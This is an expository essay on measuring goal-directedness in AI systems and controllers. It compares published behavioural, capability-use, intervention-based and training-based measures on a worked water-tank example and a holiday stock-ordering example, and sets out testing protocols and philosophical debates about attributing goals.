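In the tank, a wide enough search over possible goals would remove even the difference between the reactive controller and the others. One possible goal is to make the level follow the exact course 20, 20, 20, 14, 16, 18, 20. Only the reactive controller's valve settings produce that course, so it scores 11.3 for this goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal.

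### Why ordinary runs are not enough

The cue rule and the planner produce identical records in ordinary runs, so any score calculated from those records will be the same for both. Even Richens and colleagues' method for recovering a world model from choices needs choices made under many different goals.

An older measure illustrates this well because it is meant to distinguish goal-seekers from mechanisms. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an "agent", described by the goal it pursues, or a "device", described by a table from inputs to outputs. Each description starts with a probability of one half, which an observer updates after each action according to how well that description predicted it.

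Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. They also point out that a purely reactive system can look very much like an agent. For example, one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo picks strong moves without searching ahead. Its goal of winning can be described in one short sentence, while describing its mechanism means listing a huge number of weights.

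For the tank, suppose the agent description is a system that aims for a level of 20 and sometimes errs, and the device description is a table with a valve setting for each combination of gauge reading and time since the light. After one ordinary run, the probability of being an agent is 99.99% for both the cue rule and the planner, and 97% for the reactive controller. After ten runs, it is almost zero for the reactive controller, which keeps making the same two mistakes at steps 3 and 4, but still close to 100% for the cue rule. The cue rule is a table of responses, but assuming the goal lets an observer predict those responses from the start, without having to learn the table entry by entry.

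Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone. They assume that a world model guides the agent. Someone testing the tank network doesn't yet know whether a world model guides it, and so starts with less information.

The tester can learn more by calculating scores on altered runs, which MacDermott and colleagues suggest for their own measure but leave to future work. Suppose the tester announces a draw of 2 units instead of 6. The planner again follows the only best policy, so it scores 11.3. The reactive controller, with a cost of 4, scores about 3.8, and the cue rule, with a cost of 8, scores about 1.9. The measure now separates the planner from the cue rule. It also ranks the cue rule below the reactive controller, because the controller's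 lack of preparation does less harm here.

With a reversed valve, the tester has to check the sign of β. The formula allows β to be negative, which describes a system that tries to fail, so a system that does far worse than chance can also score highly. The cue rule, with a cost of 700 in the reversed tank, scores more than 1.9, over twice the reactive controller's score in ordinary runs. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction that makes the score negative for anything that does worse than random. Change tests need this correction because they are designed to make reflexes fail.

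Altered runs still don't separate the planner from a network that applies a formula, because the two send the same commands on these tests.

### How much of its ability a system uses

A system may do badly because it is not trying or because it is not able. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his co-authors try to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

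GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R_c is the best result possible with the system's capabilities. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak system can score 1 by doing its limited best.

To estimate R_c, the researchers used tasks that divide into parts. In one, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model judged the height of a single block when that was its whole task. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that judged blocks with the same accuracy and always chose the two it judged tallest. R_c is the average result of these simulations,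 and the researchers compared the model's real attempts against it.

Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some, the model also had to build the towers step by step while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting Wikipedia passages.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 for goal-directedness, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and having more text to read did not explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

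The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring closest to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its prompt encouraged it, but still not as good as its abilities allowed. All eight models are now several generations old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to current models, but the method applies to any model whose abilities a tester can measure separately.

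In the tank, the result is the cost with a minus sign. Random valve settings cost 200 on average and the best policy costs 8, so the reactive controller scores

(200 − 56) / (200 − 8) = 144/192 = 0.75

and the cue rule and the planner both score 1. This calculation assumes that all three systems are able to forecast the draw. If a separate test shows that the reactive controller can't, the best the tester can expect from it is to correct each error as fast as the valve allows. That costs 56, so R_c equals R and the reactive controller also scores 1. It makes full use of its one ability.

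The same reasoning can give the cue rule a score above 1. Suppose the tester checks separately whether the system can predict the level under different valve settings, finds that the system cannot, and sets its expected cost at 56 as well. In ordinary runs its cost is 8, so it scores 192/144, or about 1.33. Everitt and colleagues would take this as a sign that the tester has misjudged the system's capabilities. Here it is more useful to read the score as a sign that the system is probably relying on a learned response, since it prepares perfectly but cannot predict what its preparation does. The tester has to be sure that the separate check was fair, though, because a network might make predictions that it can't report.

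Conversely, a language model that predicts the levels correctly when asked, but acts only after the error appears, would score 0.75. Since the model can forecast the levels, the shortfall shows that it doesn't use the forecast when it acts.

The method assumes that a model can see how the parts of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues note that if it can't, a poor result might reflect weak planning ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They inspected the models' records and found that they nearly always had the right approach, sometimes after a hint. They treat planning ability as a confound, whereas in the tank the tester is looking for planning. They also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt, not other aims it may have from training, such as keeping its answers short, or habits such as the detours to useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids.

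The three regulators also score differently on this measure in altered runs. With a draw of 2 units, random settings have an average cost of 72, so the planner scores 1, the reactive controller 0.94 and the cue rule 0.89. With a reversed valve, the planner still scores 1, but the reactive controller falls to −0.75 and the cue rule to −2.60. The scores are close in the first case because random settings do so badly that even a badly timed response looks good by comparison. A tester who relied on the score alone might not notice that the cue rule had prepared for a draw that needed no preparation.

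### Acting differently if actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the change test part of its definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The prices and the rock may both be ideal for the result they produce. But the firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them, while the rock would stay the same in a wider pipe.

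Their worked example resembles the reversed valve. A mouse stands on ice between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, so it should choose right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid opposite to the direction it chose, and the mouse knew this, it should choose left. If the mouse's choice changes along with the ice, that is evidence that the mouse chooses its direction for the sake of where it will end up.

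Kenton and colleagues add two checks that suit the tank. The first tests whether the system adapts because of its action's effects. The experimenter makes the action ineffective, tells the system, and sees whether it still responds to other changes. If a network learns that the valve is disconnected, it has no reason to send different commands before a draw of 6 units than before a draw of 2. The cue rule still opens the valve fully after the light. A network that applies a formula may also keep adjusting its commands to the size of the draw, unless training covered disconnected valves. This check could therefore identify such a network when reversing the valve does not.

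The second check tests whether the system values something for its own sake or as a means to something else. For example, a network might be regulating either the water level in a tank or the pressure at the bottom. In a simulation, the experimenter can make the pressure independent of the level and announce this. If the network still adapts its commands to changes in how the valve affects the level, it values the level itself. If it stops, it was using the level to control the pressure.

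By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies from reinforcement learning are not agents either, because their weights are fixed after training. Such a policy would adapt only if someone retrained it.

That verdict needs qualifying if a network can receive news through its inputs. A language model told in its prompt that the valve now works backwards may send different commands even though its weights have not changed. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how the tester describes the announcement. The system has adapted if the announcement is described as its way of learning about the valve. But if the tester treats the announcement as just another observation, the policy is unchanged, because it always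 included a response to that announcement.

MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent because the result depends on how the tester models the system. Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires the tester to label some variables as ordinary and others as "mechanisms", which fix how the ordinary ones depend on each other. The tester can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. Kenton and colleagues accept a related point, that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the tester includes.

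For the tank, it is better to treat the announcement as news about a mechanism. People also learn of changes through their senses, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when someone informs them. Refusing to count a network's response because it learns of the change through its inputs would exclude people too. The definition then gives the right answer for the three regulators, since the planner adapts to the reversed valve and the other two do not. But it covers only whether a system adapts, and a network with stored responses or a formula can also adapt.

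### The process that made the system

The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, even though the thermostat alone is not one. They say the same of a reinforcement learning policy and its training process. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

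The cue rule does so well on measures of ordinary behaviour because training fitted it to the goal. Training tried many valve settings, compared how well they worked and kept the good ones. A score such as MEG registers this fit whether or not the network itself compares options. If developers retrained the network in a reversed tank, they would get a rule that drained where the old one filled. Similarly, the bacterial population studied by Tagkopoulos and colleagues weakened a link over generations, though no single cell could revise it.

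A company that regularly retrains a deployed cue rule on recent data will eventually have a rule that works with a reversed valve, but only after some runs have gone badly. A planner that is given information about the reversal handles it in the first run. Someone who wants to know how a product will behave tomorrow should therefore test the network with its weights frozen, but for behavior over a year, the network and its training together may matter.

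### Measures based on training, storage or a checklist

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy might have come about. One way to produce a policy is to pick it at random. Another is to pick a random reward function and find a policy that does nearly as well on it as possible. A third also starts from a reward function, but one that rewards only a few states, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. The measure is the ratio

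G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed method) / P(π | less goal-directed method)

and Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate it. In 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each, the most useful clue for telling optimised policies from random ones was whether a policy stayed where it was. Optimised policies did so less often.

For the language model LLaMA-2-7B, Xu and Rivera varied the training signal instead of the reward function. They fine-tuned copies of the model on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token and others on one random token per problem. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even in copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed copies scored on ten tokens between the two.

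This measure does search the network's internals, but for traces of the training signal. The same penalty could train one tank network to plan and another to follow the cue rule, so recognising the signal would not show which had resulted. The measure also suits regulation poorly because it uses rare rewards as the mark of far-sighted behaviour, whereas a regulator incurs a penalty at every step where its variable is off target.

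*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, is closer to what a tester needs. It proposes tests by intervention to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. Such tests could establish whether a network contains a set-point, but a thermostat stores one too, so storage alone would not distinguish a planner from a reactive controller. The paper places simple dynamical systems, organisms and AI on a continuum, where a thermostat's stored goal would count as some degree of goal-directedness even though the thermostat forecasts nothing.

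*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) mixes several of these properties in a test meant to help regulators and developers decide how much oversight an AI system needs. It scores systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, which it takes from American case law and philosophical accounts of intent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reproduces the lowest level of the purpose scale: "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." The tank's regulators show why it is better to score these two properties separately. A purely reactive controller can store a set-point, which represents its goal. The cue rule is not purely reactive, but the part of it that prepares for the draw represents no goal.

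### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' formula, Xu and Rivera's classifier, and the assumptions behind both.

Their main difficulty with behavioural measures is that the same actions fit many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or something yellow. Each description can be made more specific without limit, and a score for "wanting cheese" depends on which one the tester has chosen. The same problem arises with the tank, where a network may be regulating the level, the pressure or the gauge reading.

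Experiments can separate many of these possibilities. An experimenter can offer the mouse yellow wax, add a unit to the tank's gauge reading, or lower a block into the water. If two goals lead to the same behaviour under every change the tester can make, they also lead to the same predictions, so for most purposes the tester need not choose between them. But this holds only for changes that somebody has thought of and tried. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every simulated tank could still lead to different behaviour in a real one.

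Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which MEG is zero for every system. If a grid contains no cheese, or if every path leads to the same black hole, wandering at random is as good as any other policy. MEG would likewise be zero for all three regulators if the valve were disconnected. Rajcic and Søgaard call these problems technical and easy to address, and a tester can avoid them by choosing a task in which the system's actions affect the result.

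The calculations are harder in a world with several agents. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects the first to do. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limit for tasks like running a vending business, where the manager bargains with suppliers that respond to its offers. In a controlled test, the experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing in advance what the suppliers and customers do, but this makes the task less realistic.

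Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network does not settle the question either, because different systems can realise the same goal in entirely different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance.

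That result suggests that it is hard to classify separately trained networks by comparing their raw weights, since networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Xu and Rivera's classifier succeeded, but it used activity instead of weights, and its models all started as copies of LLaMA-2-7B. The tank test doesn't require different networks to encode goals in the same way, because the experimenter reads and edits forecasts in one network at a time.

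El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard cite this finding and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If a trained network works this way, an experimenter may find no stored goal in it even though its behaviour is flexible. The lack of a set-point is therefore weak evidence against planning, much weaker than a lack of forecasts of what each valve setting would do.

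A philosophical objection underlies these. Dennett's intentional stance justifies attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure built on this stance describes the fit between the system and the observer's model of it, and can't also be taken to reveal a hidden property of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a related conclusion through a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from Dennett's puzzle of what decides whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency, and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

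A relative measure need not be arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but observers who use the same frame agree on it. Once a tester has fixed the variables, the announcement, and the permitted valve settings, there is a fact about whether the network sends −2 or +2 in the reversed tank, and about whether editing its forecast for one setting changes its choice. The objection is strongest against using a single number to measure how goal-directed a system is in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a network's early action depends on a prediction of what that action will do.

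Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures can be practical tools if users state the assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They propose observing systems in realistic simulations, under varying constraints, without first deciding what goals the systems have. A series of altered tanks is a small simulation of that kind, although the two have in mind worlds with many agents.

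### The measures side by side

The table shows each regulator's result on the measures that give a definite answer for the tank. "Told" means the experimenter announces the change and keeps the weights frozen.

| Measure | Reactive controller | Cue rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, ordinary runs, goal of keeping the level at 20 | 0.84 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| MEG, ordinary runs, any goal about the levels | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
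| MEG, told that the draw is 2 units | 3.8 | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| Probability of being an agent, after ten ordinary runs | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Use of capabilities, ordinary runs, forecasting assumed for all | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Use of capabilities, ordinary runs, forecasting tested separately | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Use of capabilities, told that the draw is 2 units | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Use of capabilities, told that the valve is reversed | −0.75 | −2.60 | 1 |
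| Adapts when told that the valve is reversed | No | No | Yes |
| Adapts if its makers can redesign or retrain it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

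## Reading the results and avoiding false verdicts

No published score distinguishes the tank's regulators in every condition, so a judge has to consider together whether the system acted before the disturbance, whether it adapted to announced changes, and whether editing its forecasts changed its actions.

| Result | Strongest conclusion allowed | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No action before the disturbance | The system did not prepare for this disturbance in this task | Calculate whether preparing would have lowered the cost, then test whether the system can forecast the disturbance |
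| Early action that fails the change tests | The system anticipates by a clock, a built-in rule or a learned cue | Remove the cue to see whether the system was counting steps, and check that it registered the announced change |
| Early action that passes the change tests, with no evidence from inside | The system adapts as a planner would, but stored responses or a formula could explain this | Disconnect the valve, try new combinations of changes, and look inside for forecasts of each action's consequences |
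| Early action that passes the change tests, and edited forecasts that alter the action as a planner's calculation predicts | In the tasks tested, the system prepares because of what it predicts its actions will do | Edit other forecasts in less familiar tasks, and measure how much of the early action depends on them |

A decoded forecast alone is not enough for the last row. If a network holds correct forecasts for every valve setting and still fails the change tests, the judge can conclude that it has a world model that doesn't control its preparation.

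Many systems will not match any row exactly. When the tester announces a draw of 2 units instead of 6, a planner leaves the valve shut at step 3, while the cue rule opens it by 2 units. A network that opens it by half a unit has moved three-quarters of the way from the cue rule's response to the planner's, and that fraction is more informative than a verdict of "planner" or "not a planner". The tester should also look at individual runs, because a network that opens the valve by 2 units in a quarter of the runs and leaves it shut in the rest also averages half a unit.

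### When a planner fails the test

A planner won't prepare if preparation brings no benefit. The extreme case is Rajcic and Søgaard's grid without cheese, where every move is as good as any other. A less obvious case is InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 stock-ordering problems in which orders are free and leftover stock costs money to hold. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SabreAgent* that when deliveries are immediate, looking ahead never justifies a larger order in these problems. If demand is also steady, the best policy is to plan only for the current week. So an agent that never stocked up early would be acting correctly. The control is to run a simple planning program on the task first. If the program doesn't act early, the task can't reveal anticipation.

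A system may also have the right aim but be unable to forecast. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that Petersson describes, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model wrongly believed that its orders had arrived and so failed to stock the machine. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist and finally announced that the business was closing. Someone who saw only the empty machine might conclude that the model didn't aim to keep it full. To tell which is missing, the aim or the forecast, the tester can supply the forecast, for example by telling the system that 6 units will leave the tank at step 4. If the system now prepares, it had the aim and lacked the forecast. If it still doesn't, the tester should check whether it can predict what the valve does.

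A system that has not understood an announced change can look indifferent to it, like the rats that had to taste the sugar water again before they stopped pressing for it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) add that making hungry rats thirsty changes how they work for sugar water only if they have already had both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. If a network fails after only an announcement, the tester can give it a practice run without a draw and repeat the test.

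Finally, getting a forecast may add more to the penalty than it saves. Suppose the tank's light precedes a draw of 6 units half the time and a draw of 2 units otherwise, and the network can send a query to learn which is coming. With the answer, its average penalty is 4, not counting the query. Without it, the best policy opens the valve by 1.2 units at step 3 and fully at step 4, for an average penalty of 6.4. If a query adds more than 2.4 to the penalty, a planner won't send one, and its valve settings won't vary with the size of the draw. The control is to remove the penalty for querying and see whether the network starts sending queries.

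### When a system passes without planning

The prompt may already describe the behaviour the tester hopes to find. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) gave language models an ordering task that required choosing a quantity before learning the demand. One prompt described the model as a risk-seeking manager who preferred to over-order, and another as a cautious one who preferred to under-order. Large orders under the first prompt would not show that a model had predicted high demand. A tester should delete any such description, keep the facts about demand and delivery, and see whether the early orders continue.

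The altered task may resemble something in the training data, as a shortage in a shop would for a language model. The tester can use new numbers in every run and also choose a change for which the familiar response is wrong. If the network is small, the tester can search its training data for the combinations used in the test.

Sometimes the forecast comes from the surrounding software or its designers. In SabreAgent, the ordering system that Liu and colleagues built for InventoryBench, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read product descriptions such as "winter coat" before deployment and drew up a 52-week curve of relative demand for each product. The designers then froze the curves. In operation, statistical software forecasts demand and sets the orders without using a language model. An observer who saw orders rise before winter could easily conclude, wrongly, that a language model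 was looking ahead at that moment.

Removing one component at a time guards against this error. Liu and colleagues found that the human-designed core scored 0.618 alone, on a scale where 1 means meeting all demand with no leftover stock. The two parts that came from the language model added about 0.014.

In the most extreme case, someone else decides every action. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a marionette example used by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. A marionette may move like a person with plans, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about its movements explain each one. The two philosophers argue that language agents are different because no designer has beliefs about their particular outputs. A prompt that dictated each day's order would remove that difference.

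The last error is to choose the regulated variable after seeing the behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines describing a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would and invented the desire to match.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. Staff can visit the machines only on working days, and fuller machines attract more customers. An agent that fills its machines before a holiday may be preparing for higher demand, making up for the missing visits, or using full shelves to attract customers. A tester who picks one of these explanations after seeing the results can make almost any stock order look like good regulation. The tester should therefore write down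 the variable, its set-point and the expected response to each change before the first run, and then disturb the variable to confirm that the agent regulates it.

A report on such a test should state:

- the regulated variable, the set-point and the disturbance, and when the tester chose them;
- what the best policy and a reactive controller would do in the same task, with their costs;
- the full prompt, the tools and any forecasts that the surrounding software supplies;
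- whether the weights were frozen, and which changes the training covered, as far as anyone knows;
- how the tester announced each change and checked that the system had registered it;
- the results of every run, including failures, and of any edits inside the network.

### An agent that orders more before a holiday

Suppose a language model manages a storeroom and has to end each day with 100 cans in it. Customers normally buy 10 cans a day, so the model orders 10 each morning. As in AutoVend, an order arrives three days later. Day 60 is a holiday, when customers will buy 40 cans. On day 57, the model orders 40.

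This order arrives on the morning of the holiday and keeps the evening stock at 100. A reactive controller would order the usual 10 and end the holiday with 70 cans. Even if it ordered the missing 30 the next morning, they would not arrive until day 64. Its stock would be 30 cans short on four evenings, for a total squared penalty of 3,600.

The order of 40 rules out a reactive controller, but at least three explanations remain. The agent may have learned a habit in training of ordering 40 before any holiday. It may be following an instruction, if its prompt contains a sentence such as "Order 40 cans three days before a holiday." Or it may have predicted the stock that would result from different orders and chosen 40 on that basis. AutoVend's prompt contains no such instruction, since it describes what affects demand without prescribing a strategy. However, the daily report lists upcoming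 holidays, which could trigger a habit tied to the word "holiday".

Three further trials can separate these explanations. The tester deletes the instruction from all of them and starts each with a fresh copy of the agent:

| Trial | Habit | Instruction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holiday is as before | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| The building will be closed on the holiday, so nobody will buy anything | 40 | 10 | 0 |
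| Demand is 40 again, but the supplier will send two cans for each one ordered on day 57 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The numbers are the orders that each explanation predicts for day 57. In the first trial, an agent that had only been following the instruction goes back to ordering its usual 10 cans. Closing the building then distinguishes planning from simple habit. AutoVend is a realistic basis for this trial because its five types of site respond differently to holidays.

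An agent could still order nothing for the closed building out of a second learned habit, that closed businesses need no deliveries. The supplier's two-for-one offer is harder to handle by habit, because the familiar response is to buy more. An agent that aims for 100 cans should order fewer, which requires it to account for the effect of its own order as well as what customers will do.

If the agent orders 40, 0 and 20 cans, it has passed the change tests, but it might have divided the expected sales by the number of cans delivered per can ordered, without comparing any alternatives. A tester with access to the model's activity can look for forecasts of the stock under different orders and edit them. Without that access, the tester may be able to edit forecasts in the agent's notes, since AutoVend gives its agents a notebook that survives when the software shortens the conversation. Suppose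 the agent writes that an order of 30 would leave 90 cans and an order of 40 would leave 100. The tester could raise both forecasts by 10 in a copy of the notebook. If the agent then orders 30, the written forecasts guide its choice. If it still orders 40, it may have noticed the error or recalculated, so this result alone doesn't count against planning.

Profit alone would not show whether the agent is goal-directed, because a system can manage stock well by following rules that its designers wrote. In AutoVend, a rule-based inventory program did better than four of the five language-model agents.

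### What a pass means

Suppose the agent passes every change test and nobody can look inside it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether passing shows that the agent has a goal.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by taking the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. On this view, a trained model has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour across enough situations. We choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

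In Dennett's best argument, Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. They foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. But unless they also see him as wanting the shares, they miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. The tank example has a similar pattern. A planner sends +2 to an ordinary valve and −2 to a reversed one, and someone who listed only the commands would miss that both fill the tank.

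Dennett also argues that demanding behaviour limits what can be inside a system. A thermostat's mechanism is so simple that it could regulate the water in a tank instead if connected to different equipment. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, it could work in fewer other settings, and building it from separate responses soon becomes impractical. But Dennett does not infer that beliefs and desires must correspond to distinct parts of the machinery, which is a further empirical question. Evidence from inside a network would bear on that question, but on this view the network could have a goal either way.

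Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter condition. Attributing a goal to a system is justified when the goal unifies behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals, and no one chemical process explains exactly those cases. A thermostat fails the condition because its switch explains everything it does. A network that applies one formula to every tank is a doubtful case by this standard, since the formula covers the same behaviour as the goal.

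In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is intentional only if it results from a desire and a belief about what the action will bring about. Successful prediction alone doesn't meet this criterion. They argue that evolution makes behaviour look rational in natural conditions whatever its cause, so researchers have to test animals where the usual relations between actions and results no longer hold.

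A pigeon experiment illustrates this. The bird had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, so it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died away because food no longer followed the signal. Once the bird stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. A bird that understood the effect of pecking would have had no reason to resume, since holding back had just brought it food.

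An experimenter could build the same trap into the tank by announcing that adding water at step 3 will cancel the draw. In whole units, a planner adds 1 unit at step 3 and drains it at step 4, for a penalty of 1. The cue rule and a network that applies the usual formula for a draw of 6 both fill the tank anyway, for a penalty of 24 each.

Dennett could accept this verdict on the pigeon, because we would predict its behaviour badly if we assumed that it understood the effect of pecking. The two sides disagree only when a system behaves as predicted in every test but for the wrong reasons. Heyes and Dickinson's strongest point is that anyone who attributes goals to a system must be able to say what evidence would count against them. Otherwise, people could attribute intentions to sunflowers for following the light. They also accept that no single experiment is decisive, since a failure may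 mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin judges whether a system has a goal by how its behaviour came about. He concludes that AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, has no goal, even though an observer could predict its labels well by assuming that it wants to get them right. Its labels have no effect on which picture comes next, and its training never rewarded a label for making later success possible. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can strengthen an action because of the rewards it leads to later, and Butlin counts systems trained this way as agents in a minimal sense.

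The cue rule would qualify if reinforcement learning produced it, because training would have kept the early valve opening for its later benefit. It would not qualify if an engineer had written it, although both versions would send identical commands. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding form of agency, "action for reasons", in systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of any agent.

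The behavioural approach has one advantage over accounts based on internal causes. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that inferring goals from a pattern of behaviour already requires some consistency, while a system with real internal goals and forecasts could keep undoing its own work. For example, an agent might order 40 cans because it correctly predicts the holiday's sales, then throw 30 away the next time it reads about storage costs. Shea argues that accounts based on internal representations should therefore also require mechanisms that keep a system's actions consistent. A tester who edits one forecast at one step should also follow the agent through the rest of the run.

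Dennett's standard is enough for someone who only needs to predict the agent's orders in conditions like those tested. But the claim that the agent orders early because it predicts the order's effects is causal, and it would be false if the agent were instead following a formula that produces the same orders. The decision table therefore allows this claim only when editing the agent's forecasts changes what it does.
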